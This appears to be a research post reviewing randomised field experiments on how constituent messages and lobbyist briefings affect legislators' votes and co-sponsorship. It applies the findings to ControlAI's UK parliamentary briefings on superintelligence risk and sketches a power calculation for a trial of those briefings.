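Daniel Bergan worked with a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly chose which of 120 state legislators would get emails from constituents, then recorded how they all voted on two pivotal occasions. He estimated that the emails raised support by 20 percentage points. Each legislator in the email group got only about three, according to *Writing your representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists.

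The effect was statistically significant, but the sample of 120 was small. A simple comparison between two groups of 60 has a margin of error of up to 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller than 20 points.

Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested the same idea by phone in a study of all 148 Michigan legislators, using a bill that would require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called voters, read them a short account of a boy who had killed himself after being assaulted, and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Legislators were assigned to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls over two weeks.

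Legislators in the three groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls had no detectable additional effect, but the groups were too small to rule one out. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) suggests that a handful of calls is enough to have an effect because state legislators hear from so few people on most subjects. He expects smaller effects on well-publicised or polarising issues.

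Michigan is a better guide for the UK than New Hampshire. A member of Michigan's lower house represents about 90,000 people, nearly as many as an MP, while a member of New Hampshire's represents only about 3,000. ControlAI's UK supporters have sent about 15 emails per MP, not many fewer than the 22 calls that worked in Michigan. But they sent them over many months, and an email takes less effort than a phone call. Most MPs also weren't about to vote on a bill about superintelligence.

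Members of Congress are harder to reach with messages. *Writing your representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week for each member in 2013. Its rough model implies that campaigners would need about 19,000 messages for a 1% chance of changing the result of a congressional vote.

Advocates can also tell legislators what their constituents think. Before a special session in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending plans and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Coppock's *Information Spillovers* (2015) reanalysed the votes and found evidence that the information had also reached legislators in the other half. It estimated the total effect at about twice what Butler and Nickerson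 had reported.

García Martínez shows MPs a national poll. The New Mexico result suggests that she should also bring figures for the MP's own constituency, though these would help her only where local people agree with her.

### The same briefing from two people

The closest match to ControlAI's meetings is an experiment in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018). Zelizer ran it while interning for the bipartisan veterans' caucus of a state legislature in an unnamed state in the American South. He chose 16 bills about veterans and briefed 76 legislators one to one, each on four of the bills picked at random. He gave them a one-page research report on each bill, covering the problem, the cost and the changes to the law.

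All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, and Zelizer saw 74 of them in person within about three weeks. They co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 9.6, so the effect was probably real but may have been small.

Zelizer gave a critical briefing on one bill, which contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who heard it were 16 percentage points less likely to co-sponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. They were therefore responding to what he told them, not just to a reminder that veterans' bills existed. He also found that briefings worked best on legislators already inclined to support a bill and had little effect on the rest.

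The next year, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether it mattered who gave the briefing (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). They assigned 81 legislators in the same chamber to be briefed by the caucus staffer, to be briefed by an outside advocate or to get no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, hosted a local television show and knew many of the members. He met 22 of his 24 legislators face to face and gave them the same information as the staffer.

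The staffer's briefings raised co-sponsorship by about 4 points after adjusting for which bills he happened to cover. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and trust nonpartisan staff more.

That is a reasonable reading, but the comparison involves only one staffer and one advocate. The staffer was again Zelizer himself. He may have been better at explaining bills than the advocate, and he knew what the experiment was testing.

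Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a north-eastern state, with about 200 legislators in each. A college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed members about higher education funding and asked them to tweet their support. None of the experiments found a detectable effect. In the first two combined, legislators who got the research in both years tweeted support 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who never got it.

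In those two experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research report to only some of them. The experiments therefore tested whether including the report made the request more effective, not whether the request itself works. In the third experiment, legislators in the comparison group got no email, and nobody in either group tweeted.

Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by other researchers. Alan Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but he found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Christian Grose and colleagues had lobbyists talk to legislators' staff about a budget item. Legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner instead of talking in the capitol building.

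### A trial about AI

At least one randomised trial has tested messages about AI on policymakers. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. The researchers recorded whether anyone in each office clicked a link to read more, or registered for or attended a webinar.

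Offices that got a story were 30% more likely to engage than those that got only the description, and expert facts did no better than stories, according to the researchers' own account on The Living Library. The 30% is a proportional increase, so if 10 in 100 offices responded to the description alone, 13 in 100 would respond to a story. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that messages about ethical harm did as well as messages about economic competitiveness among members of both parties.

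This supports García Martínez's use of memorable examples alongside expert warnings, at least for getting attention. But the stories the researchers mention are about competition with China and a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, not extinction. Clicking a link also doesn't show whether a legislator agreed.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Who delivered the message | Act measured | Effect |
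|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire (Bergan) | Constituents, by email | Vote | 20 points |
| Michigan (Bergan and Cole) | Constituents, by phone | Vote | 12 points |
| Southern state, first year (Zelizer) | Caucus staffer, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 5 points |
| Southern state, second year (Camp and colleagues) | Caucus staffer, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 4 points |
| Southern state, second year (Camp and colleagues) | Outside advocate, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | None detectable |
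| North-eastern state, three trials (Camp and colleagues) | Lobbyists, by email and post | Tweeting support | None detectable |

Who delivered the message explains these results better than anything else. Constituents and a caucus employee had an effect, while people lobbying for an organisation or a cause did not. A legislator learns something about voters from a constituent's call, which is useful even if the caller knows nothing about the bill. Legislators also know that lobbyists have a reason to leave out unfavourable facts.

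The table doesn't show legislators agreeing more readily to smaller requests. Constituents changed votes while lobbyists couldn't get tweets, even though a tweet is a smaller commitment than a vote. It may matter more whether the legislator has to decide anyway. Everyone in Michigan's legislature had to deal with the bullying bill, but tweeting about student aid was optional.

Lobbying probably works better on unfamiliar issues, because legislators with no settled opinion have less to defend. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, and bullying got little attention in Michigan. In the north-east, by contrast, dozens of colleges were lobbying on student aid during one of the trials, so one more email could easily have made no difference. But unfamiliarity can't be enough, since the outside advocate had no detectable effect when briefing legislators on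 bills that got just as little attention.

Camp and colleagues suggest timing as another reason for their results. The lobbyists arrived when the bills were already written, and lobbying may have more effect earlier, when a few members are deciding what a bill should contain. ControlAI's work with Alex Sobel is closer to this early lobbying than its collection of signatures is.

### What carries over to briefings on extinction

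The largest effect of lobbying in any of these trials was 20 points, and for in-person briefings it was about 5. ControlAI's briefings would have had an effect of 50 points if every briefed signatory had signed because of the briefing. Self-selection probably accounts for some of ControlAI's success.

Members who agreed to a meeting may well have been more sympathetic already, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in signing rates. ControlAI briefed about 160 UK parliamentarians or their offices, and roughly half signed the statement. Among the other 1,500 or so UK legislators, about 3% signed. If the briefings had achieved nothing, members willing to take a meeting would have had to be about 16 times as likely to sign as everyone else. Many of them also learned from the briefing that the statement existed, and they couldn't have signed it without knowing that.

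ControlAI's briefers are more like the veteran advocate than the caucus staffer, because they are outsiders who want something. The advocate's failure suggests that their briefings could fail too, but he was explaining technical details of bills, and an MP who has never heard that AI might cause extinction has much more to learn from a first meeting. He also met each legislator only once. *Writing your representatives* notes that, according to conventional wisdom, most of the value of lobbying comes from long relationships, which these trials didn't test.

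The results support getting information to members through people they already trust. In Zelizer's experiments, legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed were also more likely to co-sponsor the bill, an effect nearly 80% as large as that of a briefing. This makes García Martínez's belief that supporters bring in their colleagues plausible. Zelizer also had a bipartisan group of new members discuss randomly chosen bills, which raised support most among members of the party that hadn't sponsored the bill. A campaign that has only briefed people one at a time could try group discussions.

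Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that a group in Washington will meet higher-ranking people if its local supporters are known donors. We can't infer much from them about Westminster, where ControlAI usually met the parliamentarian in person anyway.

Findings about constituents' messages are harder to apply now than in 2024. Superintelligence received little publicity then, much like bullying in Michigan, but it has since become prominent, so Bergan's caveat about well-publicised issues applies. British campaigners against Brexit ran a large trial of emails to their own supporters, but it tested how to get people to write to MPs and did not measure whether MPs changed their minds.

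Alarming messages may also discourage people from writing to legislators. Magee describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Warnings that climate change threatened readers' health or food made their opinions more pro-environmental, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15% respectively. The recipients were members of the public, and extinction is a different kind of threat, but ControlAI could easily test on its own mailing list whether a milder email gets more people to contact a legislator.

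### A trial that ControlAI could run

No one appears to have randomised briefings on extinction risk. A campaign can't meet every legislator at once, so it could randomise the order of its meetings without turning anyone away.

Suppose ControlAI lists 400 backbench MPs it has neither briefed nor signed up. It pairs them by party, time in Parliament and whether they have ever mentioned AI in a debate. A researcher outside the organisation then flips a coin for each pair to decide which MP gets an invitation now, with the usual reminders, and which waits six months.

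The outcome should be an act that Parliament records, so that nobody has to rely on ControlAI's count. A supporter could table an early day motion saying that superintelligence threatens national security, and the researcher would count how many of the 400 sign it within the six months. ControlAI would ask for signatures only in its briefings. It would publish the plan beforehand so that it couldn't switch to a more flattering measure.

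The smallest effect such a trial can reliably detect, *d*, depends on the number of MPs in each group, *n*, and on the shares who sign in the waiting group, *p*₁, and the invited group, *p*₂:

*d* = 2.8 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives *d*, the size of a real effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 5% of the waiting group signs and each group has 200 MPs, *d* is about 8 percentage points, so about 13% of the invited group would need to sign.

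But many of the invited MPs won't attend. If only a third do, an 8-point difference across all invited MPs requires a 24-point effect on those who attend. The table gives the smallest detectable effect on MPs who attend, assuming that an invitation alone has no effect.

| MPs or peers in each group | If 10% accept | If a third accept | If half accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Impossible to detect | 37 points | 24 points |
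| 200 | 79 points | 24 points | 16 points |
| 400 | 52 points | 16 points | 10 points |

ControlAI could therefore test its strongest claim. If briefings lead at least 40% of attendees to sign, a trial with 200 MPs in each group would very probably detect the effect, as long as at least a third of those invited accept. That would take about 67 meetings, roughly the number García Martínez held in her first six months of systematic work. The trial would not detect an effect as small as Zelizer's, and it would be close to useless if only one in ten MPs accepted. ControlAI must already have a good idea of its acceptance rate, so it could work out whether the trial is worthwhile before starting. Matching the MPs in pairs would help a little by making the two groups more alike.

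The biggest practical problem is that MPs talk to each other. If briefed MPs persuade colleagues in the waiting group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the briefings look less effective than they are. García Martínez would have to stop asking for introductions to MPs in the waiting group, so she would lose some of her easiest meetings for six months. The researcher could also record which MPs share an office or a committee, and check whether those close to a briefed colleague signed more often, as Zelizer and Coppock did.

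Comparing two versions of the briefing would require far more meetings. If half of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings had opened with extinction and half with a milder warning, she could have detected only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points in the share who signed. Detecting a 10-point difference would require about 770 briefings, nearly twice as many as ControlAI has given in all four countries.
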